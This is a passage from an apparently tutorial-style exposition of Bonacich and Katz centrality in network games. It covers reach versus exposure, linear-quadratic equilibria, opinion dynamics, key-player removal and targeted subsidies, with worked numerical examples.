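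The distinction matters in practice because standard software, such as the network analysis package igraph, still uses the 1987 formula. igraph accepts negative values of the parameter, but it rescales the scores, so they no longer give the size of a shock's effect. The documentation for its *power centrality* function warns that a player with no outgoing links scores 0, and that users need to consider what the direction of a link represents. The scores rank players by reach only if each link runs from the player who prompts a response to the player who responds.

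### How to tell which sum a paper means

Authors use the name "Bonacich centrality" for both sums. Ballester and colleagues add up rows. In their game, as in the response rule, the entries in row i measure how player i responds to others, so the row sum is player i's exposure, which also determines player i's equilibrium effort. Their main theorem concerns symmetric networks, where exposure and reach are equal, but they note that it also holds for asymmetric networks, where the two can differ. Dasaratha (2019), in *Distributions of Centrality on Networks*, also adds up rows, but every link in his networks runs both ways, so the column sums are the same.

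Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for network aggregative games*, arrange their matrix as Ballester and colleagues do but sum its columns, so their Bonacich centrality measures reach. Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, sum the rows but describe the result as showing how a shock that begins at player i may spread through the network. With their matrix, the row sum measures how shocks to all players affect player i. Their description fits the formula if the matrix is symmetric. In the chain, however, player 3 has the largest row sum, so the description would imply that player 3's shock spreads furthest, when it reaches nobody else.

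A row sum measures reach if the entry in row i and column j records i's effect on j, and a column sum does if it records j's effect on i. Bonacich added up rows in 1987, and one of his examples is a hierarchy in which that entry means that i has power over j, so the row sum measures reach. *Italian Business-to-Business Invoicing Data* (2026), a study of the network of invoices between firms, switches between upstream and downstream centrality by transposing the matrix.

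| Source | Meaning of the entry in row i, column j | Adds up | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz | i chooses j | columns | reach, less 1 |
| Bonacich's hierarchy | i has power over j | rows | reach, before the transformation |
| Bonacich and Lloyd | i is influenced by j | columns | reach |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | i responds to j | columns | reach |
| Parise and Ozdaglar | i responds to j | columns | reach |
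| Ballester and colleagues | i responds to j | rows | exposure |
| Ferguson and colleagues | i responds to j | rows | exposure |

(For Katz, the last column assumes that people are influenced by those they choose.)

A two-player network is enough to test whether a paper's centrality formula measures reach or exposure. Suppose player 2 responds to player 1, and player 1 responds to nobody. The paper's payoffs or best responses determine where this link goes in its matrix. The formula measures reach if it then gives player 1 the higher score, and exposure if it gives player 2 the higher score. The paper's own examples can't distinguish the two if their networks are symmetric, because each player's row and column sums are then equal.

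### When some players count for more

The plain column sum treats an extra unit of action as equally valuable whoever takes it. If a unit from player m is worth γ_m instead, we multiply each entry of the column by its player's weight before adding. The 1 in the equation for reach then becomes γ_i:

v_i = γ_i + α(v_1 w_1i + v_2 w_2i + … + v_n w_ni).

Suppose player 3 in the chain runs a hospital, and each unit of that player's action counts four times as much as anyone else's. Reach becomes 2.5 for player 1, 3 for player 2 and 4 for player 3, the reverse of the original order. Equal weights rescale every player's reach by the same factor. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) gives each of four sectors in a ring a weight of ¼, with an interaction strength of 0.6. Each sector's reach is then 0.625, a quarter of the unweighted 2.5.

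The "weighted Bonacich centrality" of Ballester and colleagues puts the weights on the shocks. It multiplies each entry in a player's row by the standalone level of the player whose column the entry is in, then adds up the row. The sum is the player's equilibrium action when players have different standalone levels, not the value of that player's influence. The weighted measure in Golub's essay puts the weights on outcomes, such as the hospital's.

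### From counting links to eigenvector centrality

Changing α can change which player ranks first. When α is close to zero, walks of two or more steps contribute little, and v_i is approximately 1 + α(w_1i + … + w_ni). The ranking then depends only on the total weight of the direct responses to each player. If all links have weight 1, this total is the number of players who respond directly. Parise and Ozdaglar illustrate the change in ranking with a network that contains no loops. At an interaction strength of 0.1, the player with the most direct followers (six) ranks first. At a strength of 1, the players at the far end of the network, from whom the most walks begin, rank first.

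In Bonacich's four-person hierarchy, A has one subordinate, B, who has two, C and D. If subordinates respond to their superiors with weight 1, B's reach is 1 + 2α and A's is 1 + α + 2α². B ranks first when α is below ½, and A when it is above. Bonacich was answering a critic who had complained that Katz's index would probably rank the head of the secretarial pool above the president of the organisation. The index does so only when orders rarely travel beyond the first subordinate.

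The ranking in Katz's own example also depends on his choice of discount. He used ½, which puts A first with a reach of 14, against 13.6 for F. At 0.4, F would come first with 5.7, against 5.35 for A. The order switches at about 0.47.

At the other extreme, α approaches 1/r(W), the limit at which the series stops converging. In a network where everyone can reach everyone else, all the v_i then grow without bound, and the 1 in the equation for v_i becomes negligible. What remains is

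v_i ≈ α(v_1 w_1i + v_2 w_2i + … + v_n w_ni),

which says that v is almost an eigenvector of the transpose of W. The entries of that eigenvector are the players' eigenvector centralities. They have no natural unit, so only the ratios between them mean anything. Bonacich and Lloyd prove that reach approaches this ranking, though *On the limiting behavior of parameter-dependent network centrality measures* (2013) notes that their proof requires a matrix that can be diagonalised, meaning one with a full set of independent eigenvectors. Golub states the same limit for any network in which everyone can reach everyone, and gives a route to a proof that does not need this condition.

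Golub also notes that weights on the players matter less as α approaches the limit. If player 3 counts four times as much as each of the others in the ring, the three players' weighted reach is 2.86, 3.71 and 5.43 at α = 0.5, and 199, 200 and 201 at α = 0.99. At the higher α, a shock travels round the ring so many times that its starting distance from player 3 hardly matters.

Eigenvector centrality fails in networks where influence runs only one way. Bonacich and Lloyd demonstrate this with marriages among the leading families of fifteenth-century Florence, where a family gained status from the families whose sons married its daughters. No man married a Fioravanti daughter, but a Fioravanti man married a Guadagni daughter, and a Guadagni man married a Bischeri daughter. Because the Fioravanti have no status to pass on, eigenvector centrality gives all three families a score of zero, along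 with nine others. Giving every family a starting status of 1, with α set to 0.4, raises the three scores to 1, 1.4 and 1.56 respectively. It also moves the Albizzi above the Guasconi at the top of the list.

Rodan (2020), in *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, finds that the choice of α makes little difference in dense networks where few people have only one link, and more in sparse networks where many do. Katz suggested a range based on experience, from about half the limit up to the limit itself. In a network game, α describes how strongly the players respond, so the analyst has to estimate it from data on their behaviour rather than choose it. In Katz's group, the call-centre estimate of roughly one half would put A ahead of F, but an estimate of 0.45 would put F ahead.

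## Why do equilibrium actions follow the Leontief matrix after a shock?

The response rule x = αWx + b has been an assumption up to this point. It follows from a payoff in which the benefit of acting rises in proportion to the action and the cost rises with its square. Economists call such a payoff linear-quadratic. In the simple form used in *Learning Quadratic Games on Networks* (2018), player i receives

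u_i = b_i x_i − ½x_i² + αx_i(w_i1 x_1 + … + w_in x_n).

The first term is what the player gains from acting alone, the second is the cost, and the third is an extra gain that depends on what the others do. To find the best response, hold the others' actions fixed and differentiate with respect to x_i:

b_i − x_i + α(w_i1 x_1 + … + w_in x_n).

At player i's best response, a small change in x_i brings no further gain, so this derivative is zero. This first-order condition is player i's response rule. The second derivative is −1, so the payoff curves downwards and the solution is a maximum.

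When Karim works 14 hours, Ruth's payoff from working x hours is 15x − ½x². It peaks at 112.5 when she works 15 hours. Working one hour more or less lowers it by half a unit, and working two hours more or less lowers it by two units. Small departures from the best response therefore reduce her payoff very little, which is a reason to expect real people to follow the rule only roughly.

In a Nash equilibrium, all the first-order conditions hold, so (I − αW)x = b. If αr(W) is below 1, the only solution is x = Lb. Actions cannot be negative, so the first-order condition need not hold for a player who chooses zero. Golub rules out equilibria with such players by assuming that every b_i is positive and that actions are complements. The derivative of a player's payoff at x_i = 0 is then at least b_i, so a player choosing zero would gain by choosing a slightly higher action.

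### Differences in cost

Players' costs can rise at different rates. If player i's cost is ½c_i x_i², Golub divides the payoff by c_i, which restores the simple cost ½x_i² without changing any best response. This also divides the player's standalone level and responses to others by c_i.

Ruth and Karim could therefore gain equally from their joint work and still respond to each other unequally. Suppose an extra hour by either adds 0.5 to the value of each hour the other works, but Karim's strain rises a quarter faster than Ruth's. Ruth then responds to an extra hour from Karim with 0.5 of an hour, and he responds to an extra hour from her with 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, as in the original example.

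The ranking of Ruth and Karim then depends on how we measure the size of a shock. A bonus that adds one unit to the value of each hour raises Ruth's best response by one hour but Karim's by only 0.8. Its total effect is 1.75 hours if Ruth receives it and 0.8 × 1.875 = 1.5 hours if Karim does. Ruth therefore ranks first when we compare equal bonuses, even though Karim ranks first when we compare shocks that each shift a best response by one hour.

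### Keyness is a column sum

Golub defines a player's keyness as the change in total activity for each unit of change in b_i. Player m's equilibrium action is ℓ_m1 b_1 + … + ℓ_mn b_n, so b_i enters it with the factor ℓ_mi. Adding up the actions of all players m gives total activity, X:

X = v_1 b_1 + v_2 b_2 + … + v_n b_n.

The derivative of X with respect to b_i, and so player i's keyness, is v_i, the sum of column i.

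This formula divides the 29 hours that Ruth and Karim work by whose own motivation, or standalone level, produces them. Ruth works 15 of the hours and Karim 14, but Ruth's standalone level of 8 accounts for 1.75 × 8 = 14 hours, and Karim's, also 8, accounts for 1.875 × 8 = 15.

Keyness is a derivative, but in this game it also measures the effect of larger changes. Golub points out that total activity is linear in each b_i, so the slope is the same for a change of any size. A shock of four hours has four times the effect of a shock of one, and the effects of shocks to different players add up. This remains true until someone stops working altogether. If Karim's b fell by 11.2 hours, his hours would reach zero and Ruth's would fall to 8, and any further fall in his b would have no effect.

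### When everyone also competes with everyone

Firms that share research may still sell in the same market. One firm's expansion helps its partners through the research but takes customers from every firm, partners included. Theorem 1 of Ballester and colleagues covers such games by adding a term for uniform substitution, whose strength is γ. After dividing the payoff by the rate at which costs rise, the first-order condition becomes

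x_i = b − γX + α(w_i1 x_1 + … + w_in x_n).

Here b is the same for everyone. Each unit of total activity lowers every player's standalone level by γ, so the whole column of standalone levels shrinks by a common amount and the actions are (b − γX) times the players' exposures, e_i. Write E for the sum of all the exposures. Adding up the actions gives X = (b − γX)E, and solving for X gives the theorem's formula:

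x_i = b e_i/(1 + γE).

The equilibrium is unique if αr(W) is below 1. With γ = 0 and b = 1, each player's action equals their exposure, which in a symmetric network is also their reach. A positive γ lowers all actions by the same proportion.

The condition for equilibrium does not involve γ, but competition greatly reduces how much activity grows near the limit. In the ring of three players, E rises from 6 at α = 0.5 to 300 at α = 0.99, so total activity without competition would rise from 6b to 300b. With γ = 1/6, it rises only from 3b to 5.9b and can never exceed b/γ, which is 6b.

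A shock to a single player brings out a further consequence of competition. If b rises by one unit for player r only, the same steps give a change in total activity of

v_r/(1 + γE).

The denominator is the same for every player, so reach still ranks the players correctly. But the entries of L no longer give the effects on individuals. Player i's action now changes by ℓ_ir minus γe_i times the change in total activity. In the ring with α = 0.5 and γ = 1/6, a shock to player 1 raises total activity by 1 instead of 2.

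| Change in action after a unit rise in player 1's b | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 2 |
| γ = 1/6 | 0.81 | 0.24 | −0.05 | 1 |

Player 3 now does slightly less than before because the stimulus arriving through player 2 is too weak to make up for the extra competition.

The extra term also lets Ballester and colleagues treat games in which some pairs' actions are substitutes. They set γ to the strongest substitution between any two players and measure every other pair's effect relative to it. The resulting network has no negative weights, so the theorem applies. A missing link in that network means that the two players' actions are substitutes as strong as any in the game, not that the players ignore each other.

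### Curved responses and small shocks

In many games, a player's response weakens or strengthens as others do more. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this with the general rule

x_i = f(w_i1 x_1 + … + w_in x_n + ε_i),

where ε_i is the shock to player i and f is an increasing function, called the interaction function. The rule is the best response when player i's payoff is −½x_i² plus x_i times the right-hand side, provided that nobody responds to their own action. They set f(0) = 0. Without shocks every action is then zero, and x_i measures how far player i has moved from normal.

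To find the effect of a small shock to player r, differentiate both sides with respect to ε_r:

∂x_i/∂ε_r = f′(z_i)(w_i1 ∂x_1/∂ε_r + … + w_in ∂x_n/∂ε_r + I_ir).

Here z_i is the quantity inside f for player i, and I_ir is an entry of the identity matrix. When all the shocks are zero, every z_i is zero, so every player has the same slope f′(0). Call this slope α and collect the derivatives in a matrix D, with ∂x_i/∂ε_r in row i and column r. The equations become

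D = α(WD + I),

so (I − αW)D = αI, and D = αL. The Leontief matrix appears again, with an interaction strength equal to the slope of f at the starting point.

The aggregate outcome can be curved too. Acemoglu and colleagues write it as y = g(h(x_1) + … + h(x_n)), where h converts each player's action into a contribution and g converts the sum into the final measure. Both are zero at zero. By the chain rule, a small shock to player r changes y by g′(0)h′(0) times the sum of column r of D, and that sum is αv_r. Adding up over all the shocks gives their Theorem 2:

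y ≈ f′(0)g′(0)h′(0)(v_1 ε_1 + … + v_n ε_n).

The three slopes are the same for every player, so only v distinguishes one player's shock from another's. For small enough shocks of equal size, the player with the higher Bonacich centrality has the larger effect, as long as none of the slopes is zero.

One of them is zero if f is linear and the aggregate outcome is total payoff, which is half the sum of the squared actions, because the slope of ½x² at x = 0 is zero. The theorem's approximation is then zero for every player and cannot rank them. Ruth and Karim start at 15 and 14 hours instead of zero, and the slopes of ½x² there are 15 and 14, so we multiply the entries in each column of L by those numbers before adding them. An extra hour in Ruth's b raises their total payoff at a rate of 15 × 1.25 + 14 × 0.5 = 25.75, and one in Karim's at a rate of 15 × 0.625 + 14 × 1.25 = 26.875.

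### Why the shock picks up a factor of α

A unit change in b_i moves player i by one unit before anyone else responds. A unit change in ε_i at first moves player i by only α, because ε_i enters inside f and is multiplied by the same slope α as the neighbours' actions. With f(z) = αz, the rule is x = αWx + αε, so a shock of ε inside f has the same effect as changing b by αε.

The factor does not change the ranking, but it matters when comparing effects across different values of α. In a regular network, a unit change in b has a total effect of 1/(1 − α), while a unit of ε has a total effect of α/(1 − α). The two always differ by exactly 1. At α = 0.9 they are 10 and 9, a small proportional difference. At α = 0.1 they are 1.11 and 0.11, so confusing them would misstate the effect by a factor of ten.

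### Exact for straight lines, local for curves

The approximation in Theorem 2 is exact if f, g and h are all linear, and otherwise holds only near the starting point. In the three-player chain with f(z) = z/(2 + z) and positive shocks, the slope of f is ½ at zero and falls as z grows, so each player responds less and less to further increases. A shock of 0.1 to player 1 raises the three players' actions by 1/21, 1/43 and 1/87, which are smaller than the 1/20, 1/40 and 1/80 predicted by the Leontief matrix.

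| Shock to player 1 | Actual total effect | Predicted total effect | Prediction too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00870 | 0.00875 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.0824 | 0.0875 | 6.2% |
| 1 | 0.543 | 0.875 | 61% |

If the shock is ten times smaller, the proportional error is about ten times smaller. The ranking of players can depend on second-order effects when the shock is larger or when players have equal v.

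The starting point need not be zero, and the payoffs need not have this form. Ballester and colleagues note that for any smooth payoffs, the same analysis applies to players' responses at an equilibrium where everyone is active. The slopes of these responses may differ between players, because each player may be at a different point on a curve. An estimate of α from a quiet period might therefore be wrong for a boom, even if nobody's links or preferences have changed.

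### One equilibrium, and a shock that everyone sees

Following an equilibrium as the shock grows makes sense only if the equilibrium is unique. Acemoglu and colleagues guarantee this by limiting the steepness of f. Because the rows of their W sum to one, it is enough that any change in the input to f changes its output by at most a fixed fraction, below one, of that change. The best-response rule is then a contraction, meaning that one round of best responses brings any two different sets of actions closer together, so they cannot both be equilibria. *Economic Networks* (2022) presents Banach's contraction theorem as an extension of the Neumann series result to nonlinear responses. The theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium, which repeated best responses approach from any starting point.

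The equilibrium must also be interior, meaning that no player is at a limit such as zero hours. A player at a limit may not react to a small shock, in which case the shock doesn't spread through that player.

The third assumption is that all players know the shock, and know that the others know it, before they choose. Karim's lighter teaching load added 1.875 hours to the total because Ruth took it into account. If she hadn't heard of it, and Karim had known this, she would have stayed at 15 hours, he would have moved from 14 to 15, and the total would have risen by only 1. In any network, if only the recipient sees the shock and the others choose as before, its total effect is 1 whoever receives it, so the recipient's Bonacich centrality makes no difference. Ferguson and colleagues analyse the case where players hold different forecasts of a shock.

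Repeated play makes the assumption less demanding. If Ruth sees last week's hours and responds to them, she doesn't need to know about Karim's teaching. Their hours still approach the same equilibrium, but over several weeks.

### A rumour on the ring

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people adjust their opinions in this way, responding only to the opinions they hear and to their own initial opinion, y_i. Parise and Ozdaglar write θ for a person's stubbornness, the weight on the initial opinion when the weight on other people's is 1. If everyone is equally stubborn, the new opinion in each round is

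x_i = (w_i1 x_1 + … + w_in x_n + θy_i)/(1 + θ),

with the previous round's opinions on the right. The rows of W sum to one and nobody counts their own current opinion.

The formula above is also a best response. Suppose a person's discomfort from disagreement is the squared distance from the average opinion they hear plus θ times the squared distance from their initial opinion. Minimizing this discomfort gives the formula. The process is therefore a series of best responses, and it settles at the Nash equilibrium of the coordination game described earlier, with the initial opinion as the ideal.

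The interaction strength is α = 1/(1 + θ), so more stubborn people respond less to others. In the notation of the general rule, f(z) = z/(1 + θ) and the initial opinion enters inside f as θy_i. The final opinions are αL times θy, and since αθ = 1 − α, this is

x = (1 − α)Ly.

With θ = 1, α is ½. Suppose everyone on the ring starts with opinion 0, and a rumour raises player 1's initial opinion to 1. The first column of L is 8/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and the final opinions are half of these entries, or 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

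| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.313 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |

Player 1 loses half of its belief in the rumour in the first round, because player 3 has not yet heard it. Some of that belief returns once the rumour has gone round the ring. Because the formula is linear, Parise and Ozdaglar's results for this model hold for large rumours as well as small ones, as they note. A rumour ten times as large would leave opinions ten times as far from zero.

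The three opinions add up to 1 in every round because the ring is a regular network and (1 − α)v_i is 1 for everyone. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2025) similarly shows that final opinions have the same sum as the initial ones in networks where influence is mutual. In the ten-player star, however, the total grows if the rumour starts at the hub and shrinks if it starts at an outer player.

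The more stubborn the players are, the more the rumour stays with its first believer. The final opinions on the ring are in the ratio 1 : α : α². With θ = 3 they are 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05, and as θ approaches zero they all approach one third. At exactly θ = 0 the opinions never settle, because each player copies a neighbour and the rumour keeps circling the ring.

Papers define the stubbornness parameter differently. In *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), it is the share of weight that a person puts on their initial opinion, which equals θ/(1 + θ) in our notation. A person with a value of 1 in that paper never listens to others, while a person with θ = 1 in the ring example gives others' opinions as much weight as their own initial opinion. The paper also lets stubbornness vary between people. Everyone's final opinion is still a weighted average of the initial opinions, but a single α no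 longer describes the whole network.

The rumour lasts only because it changes player 1's inner opinion, the one player 1 keeps returning to. *Do Stubborn Users Always Cause More Polarization and Disagreement?* (2024) separates this inner opinion from the one a person expresses, and shows that the equilibrium does not depend on the opinions people express at first. If player 1 repeated the rumour once but kept an inner opinion of 0, player 2 would hold an opinion of 0.5 in the next round, player 3 would hold one of 0.25 in the round after, and the rumour's effect would fade to zero.

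## Is the player with the widest reach also the best one to remove, shield or subsidise?

In the three-player chain with α = 0.5, player 1 has the widest reach, so a small subsidy to player 1 raises total activity the most. But removing player 2 reduces total activity the most, even though player 2 ranks first in neither reach nor exposure. This is because a subsidy only adds to the influence a player sends out, while a removal stops both that influence and the influence of others that would have passed through the player.

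### Holding one player fixed

Suppose a shock hits player r, and a planner, such as a manager or a government, keeps player k's action where it was. Without the planner, k would move by ℓ_kr. We can work out the planner's effect by imagining a second shock, to k, that exactly cancels this movement. A unit shock to k moves k by ℓ_kk, so the cancelling shock must have size −ℓ_kr/ℓ_kk. It moves every other player i by ℓ_ik times that amount. Player i's movement from the two shocks together is therefore

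ℓ_ir − ℓ_ik ℓ_kr/ℓ_kk.

Parise and Ozdaglar obtain this expression from a more general result about games with constraints. It is also the total weight of the walks from r to i that avoid k. Every walk from r to k consists of a walk that ends on first reaching k, followed by a walk from k back to k, which may have no steps. Dividing ℓ_kr by ℓ_kk therefore leaves the total weight of the walks that end on first reaching k. Multiplying by ℓ_ik gives the total weight of all walks from r to i that pass through k, which the expression subtracts from ℓ_ir. If all actions are complements, the remaining walks have no negative weights, so holding k fixed can weaken the effect of a positive shock on the other players but cannot reverse it.

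In the ring with α = 0.5, suppose a unit shock hits player 1 and the planner holds player 2 fixed. Player 3 then moves by 2/7 − (4/7 × 4/7)/(8/7) = 0, and player 1 by 8/7 − (2/7 × 4/7)/(8/7) = 1. The shock does not spread beyond player 1, because it could reach player 3 only through player 2.

Parise and Ozdaglar's planner has to choose whom to hold fixed before the shocks arrive, expecting shocks of the same average size everywhere, and wants the smallest total effect. To find the best choice, add up the part of the effect that holding k fixed removes. Summing ℓ_ik over every i gives k's reach, and summing ℓ_kr over every r gives k's exposure. The saving is

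v_k e_k/ℓ_kk,

which is player k's inter-centrality. In a symmetric network reach equals exposure, and the formula becomes the b²/m of Ballester and colleagues, where b is the player's Bonacich centrality and m is the player's own diagonal entry in L. For asymmetric networks they give the same product of a row sum and a column sum.

A planner who knows the shocks should replace e_k with the distance k would move under them. If the only shock in the chain hits player 3, holding player 3 fixed prevents the whole unit of movement, while holding player 2 fixed prevents none of it.

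### From holding fixed to removing

Removing player k amounts to holding k's action at zero. A shock to k of −x_k/ℓ_kk does this, where x_k is k's equilibrium action, and it lowers total activity by v_k x_k/ℓ_kk. If every standalone level is 1, x_k equals e_k and the fall is v_k e_k/ℓ_kk, which is k's inter-centrality.

This explains why Ruth and Karim tied. Removing Ruth lowers total hours by 1.75 × 15/1.25 = 21, and removing Karim lowers them by 1.875 × 14/1.25 = 21. Karim has more reach, but Ruth works enough extra hours to offset it.

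Total activity in the chain is 4.25 when all standalone levels are 1. The last line of the table comes from solving the game again without the player.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Exposure | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Inter-centrality | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Total activity without this player | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Without player 1, player 2 does 1 and player 3 does 1.5. Without player 3, player 1 does 1 and player 2 does 1.5. Without player 2, the other two have no link and do 1 each.

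The key player is the one whose removal lowers total activity the most. Ballester and colleagues' applications include criminal networks, where the planner wants less activity, but their formula also identifies the player whose loss would reduce a firm's total activity the most. The formula still identifies the key player when everyone also competes with everyone else. Total activity is then bE/(1 + γE), which rises with the sum of exposures E, so the removal that lowers E the most also lowers total activity the most. However, the fall in total activity no longer equals the player's inter-centrality.

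### Reach and blocking

Inter-centrality is the total weight of all walks that pass through a player. The weight of the walks that start at the player is the player's reach. The weight of the rest, which start at other players, is v_k(e_k/ℓ_kk − 1), and it measures how much influence from others is blocked when the player is removed. In the chain, removing player 1 blocks none because no influence arrives there. Removing either player 2 or player 3 blocks 0.75, but player 2 has more reach and so has higher inter-centrality than player 3.

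"Shielding" a player can therefore mean two things. Insurance against a fire in a firm's own factory stops a shock from starting there, and prevents a loss proportional to the firm's reach. A guarantee that the firm's output stays the same, whatever happens to its suppliers, also stops shocks from passing through it. Inter-centrality measures the effect of the guarantee. In the chain, a planner should choose player 1 for insurance and player 2 for a guarantee.

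When α is very small, longer walks hardly matter. If all links have weight 1, a player's inter-centrality is then roughly (1 + α × the number who respond to the player) × (1 + α × the number to whom the player responds). This expands to 1 plus α times the sum of the two numbers, plus a term in α² that vanishes much faster, so for small enough α the ranking follows the sum. Parise and Ozdaglar conclude instead that it follows the product of the two numbers, each increased by one.

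### The bridge between two groups

Ballester and colleagues illustrate the key player with a network of eleven people. Player 1 connects two groups of five. Within each group, everyone is linked to everyone else, and two members are also linked to player 1. All links run both ways and have weight 1. Player 2 is one of the four people linked to player 1, and player 3 is one of the six linked only within their own group.

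| | Reach, α = 0.1 | Inter-centrality, α = 0.1 | Reach, α = 0.2 | Inter-centrality, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| Player 2 | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Player 3 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

Player 2 has five links, while the others have four, and has the widest reach at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.2. Player 2 is also the key player at α = 0.1, but player 1 is the key player at α = 0.2.

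With α = 0.2 and standalone levels of 1, removing player 1 lowers total activity by 41.67, from 91.67 to 50. The ten people who remain form two separate groups of five, in which everyone responds to the four others. Each person's activity is then 1/(1 − 0.2 × 4) = 5.

Player 2 has more reach at α = 0.2, but a larger part of it comes from walks that return to player 2. Player 2's own entry in L is 2.08, against 1.67 for player 1. Inter-centrality divides by this entry because removing a player eliminates all the returning walks at once, and counting each return separately would exaggerate the loss. Influence between the two groups can travel only through player 1. Walks between the groups are long, so they count for little at α = 0.1 but a lot at α = 0.2.

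The key player changes at an α of about 0.191. An analyst who estimated α at 0.19, with even a small margin of error, could not say which of the two it was, though the choice would then make little difference to total activity. (The example needs α to be below 0.227, since the network's spectral radius is 4.40. A footnote in the 2006 paper gives the limit as 0.213, which seems to be a slip, but both of the values in the table are safely below it.)

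The best player to remove also depends on the planner's aim. At α = 0.19, removing player 2 leaves a total activity of 41.58, and removing player 1 leaves 41.67, so player 2 is narrowly the key player. If the planner instead wants to lower the players' total payoff, which is half the sum of their squared actions, removing player 1 is clearly better, leaving 86.8 against 94.5 without player 2. Removing player 1 leaves two equal, isolated groups, which have a lower sum of squares than the network without player 2, where one group of five remains intact and very active. Ballester and colleagues note that their method extends to this aim, with a different formula.

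A planner may also be able to set a player's action directly, for instance by requiring one more hour of work. Moving player k by one unit takes a shock of 1/ℓ_kk, so the requirement raises total activity by v_k/ℓ_kk. At α = 0.2, the increase is 5 for player 1, 4.4 for player 2 and 4.2 for player 3. If the planner can only make an hour more attractive and leave the player to respond, the total effect is the player's reach, which is largest for player 2. Ballester and colleagues treat removal as the special case in which the planner sets the player's action to zero.

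### Choosing a group

Suppose the planner can remove two of the eleven players at α = 0.2. A planner who removes the best player first and then the best of those who remain starts with player 1. This separates the two groups, each with a total of 25. Removing anyone else then lowers one group's total to 10, leaving 35 overall. Ballester and colleagues point out that the best pair is players 2 and 7, who are next to the bridge on opposite sides. Removing them leaves total activity of only 24.4, because it takes a member from each group and halves the number of links to player 1.

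Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2021), in *Structural Interventions in Networks*, give a formula for the inter-centrality of any group. The cancelling shocks must now bring several actions to zero at once, so the formula uses the inverse of the block of L that belongs to the group, where the formula for one player divides by ℓ_kk. In a symmetric network with standalone levels of 1, two players i and j who have the same reach v and the same diagonal entry m have a joint inter-centrality of

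2v²/(m + ℓ_ij).

The more strongly two players affect each other, the less there is to gain from removing both, because removing either one already eliminates the many walks that pass through both.

In an example with ten players who have three links each, everyone has a reach of 2.5 at α = 0.2. Players 1 and 6 tie as key players, with inter-centralities of 5.35, while players 2 and 7 have 5.22. But players 2 and 7 have the highest joint inter-centrality of any pair, at 10.29, compared with 8.75 for players 1 and 6. Players 1 and 6 score lower as a pair because they are linked to each other, which makes ℓ_16 equal to 0.26, whereas players 2 and 7 are far apart and ℓ_27 is only 0.016.

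Checking every group soon becomes impractical, since a network of 100 players has about 17 trillion groups of ten. According to Sun and colleagues, Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou showed in 2010 that finding the best group is NP-hard. A method guaranteed to be fast on every large network would therefore also give fast methods for a whole class of difficult problems, and no such method is known.

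Picking one player at a time is still a reasonable shortcut. A group's inter-centrality counts each walk once, however many members of the group it passes through. Adding a player to a group therefore never gains more than adding the same player to a smaller part of that group. This property is called submodularity, and a general theorem about submodular functions guarantees that the shortcut achieves at least 63% of the best possible fall. Among the eleven people it achieves 84%, a fall of 56.7 out of a possible 67.2.

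### Subsidies and how much they cost

Reach is the right measure for choosing whom to subsidise if the planner wants the largest sum of actions and raising a standalone level by one unit costs the same for every player. Golub's keyness is the rate at which that sum grows as a player's standalone level rises. If the cost of a shift is also proportional to its size, the planner should spend the whole budget on the player with the highest v.

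Spending everything on one person is rarely sensible if each further shift costs more than the last. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, assume that shifting player i's standalone level by y_i costs y_i². In one of their examples, such a cost arises when a planner pays people to switch from one choice to another, starting with those who are almost indifferent and need hardly any payment. Each further person needs a little more, so the total bill grows with the square of the number who switch.

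If the planner wants to raise the sum of actions under this cost, the next unit of y_i adds v_i to the sum and costs 2y_i. The ratio of gain to cost should be the same for everyone, so the best shifts are proportional to v. Suppose the department has a budget of 1 for Ruth and Karim. Spending it all on Karim adds 1.875 hours. Raising Ruth's standalone level by 0.68 and Karim's by 0.73 costs the same and adds 2.56 hours. Reach still ranks the players correctly, but here the planner uses it to set the size of each player's shift rather than to pick one player.

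### A fixed budget and total payoff

The main results of Galeotti and colleagues are about a planner who wants to maximise total payoff. In many of the games they study, total payoff is proportional to the sum of squared actions, which equals the number of players times the sum of the squared average action and the variance of actions. Such a planner therefore cares about how activity is distributed as well as its total.

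In an example with three players in a line, the middle player and each end player respond to each other with weight 1, α is 0.5 and every standalone level is 1. The middle player's reach is 4 and each end player's is 3. Because the network is symmetric, any set of shifts in the standalone levels is a weighted sum of the three eigenvectors of W. If the planner shifts the standalone levels along one eigenvector, the actions change by that shift multiplied by 1/(1 − αλ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue.

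| Pattern of shifts | Eigenvalue | Multiplier at α = 0.5 | Multiplier at α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.41, 1 | 1.41 | 3.41 | 0.59 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1.41, 1 | −1.41 | 0.59 | 3.41 |

Write A for the square of a pattern's multiplier. Galeotti and colleagues prove that the best intervention changes the amount of each pattern already present in the standalone levels by the fraction

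A/(μ − A),

where μ is a number that falls as the budget grows. With a tiny budget μ is very large, so the fractions are in proportion to A. With a huge budget μ approaches the largest A, and the pattern with the largest multiplier takes almost all of the money. For complements, that is the first pattern, whose entries are the players' eigenvector centralities.

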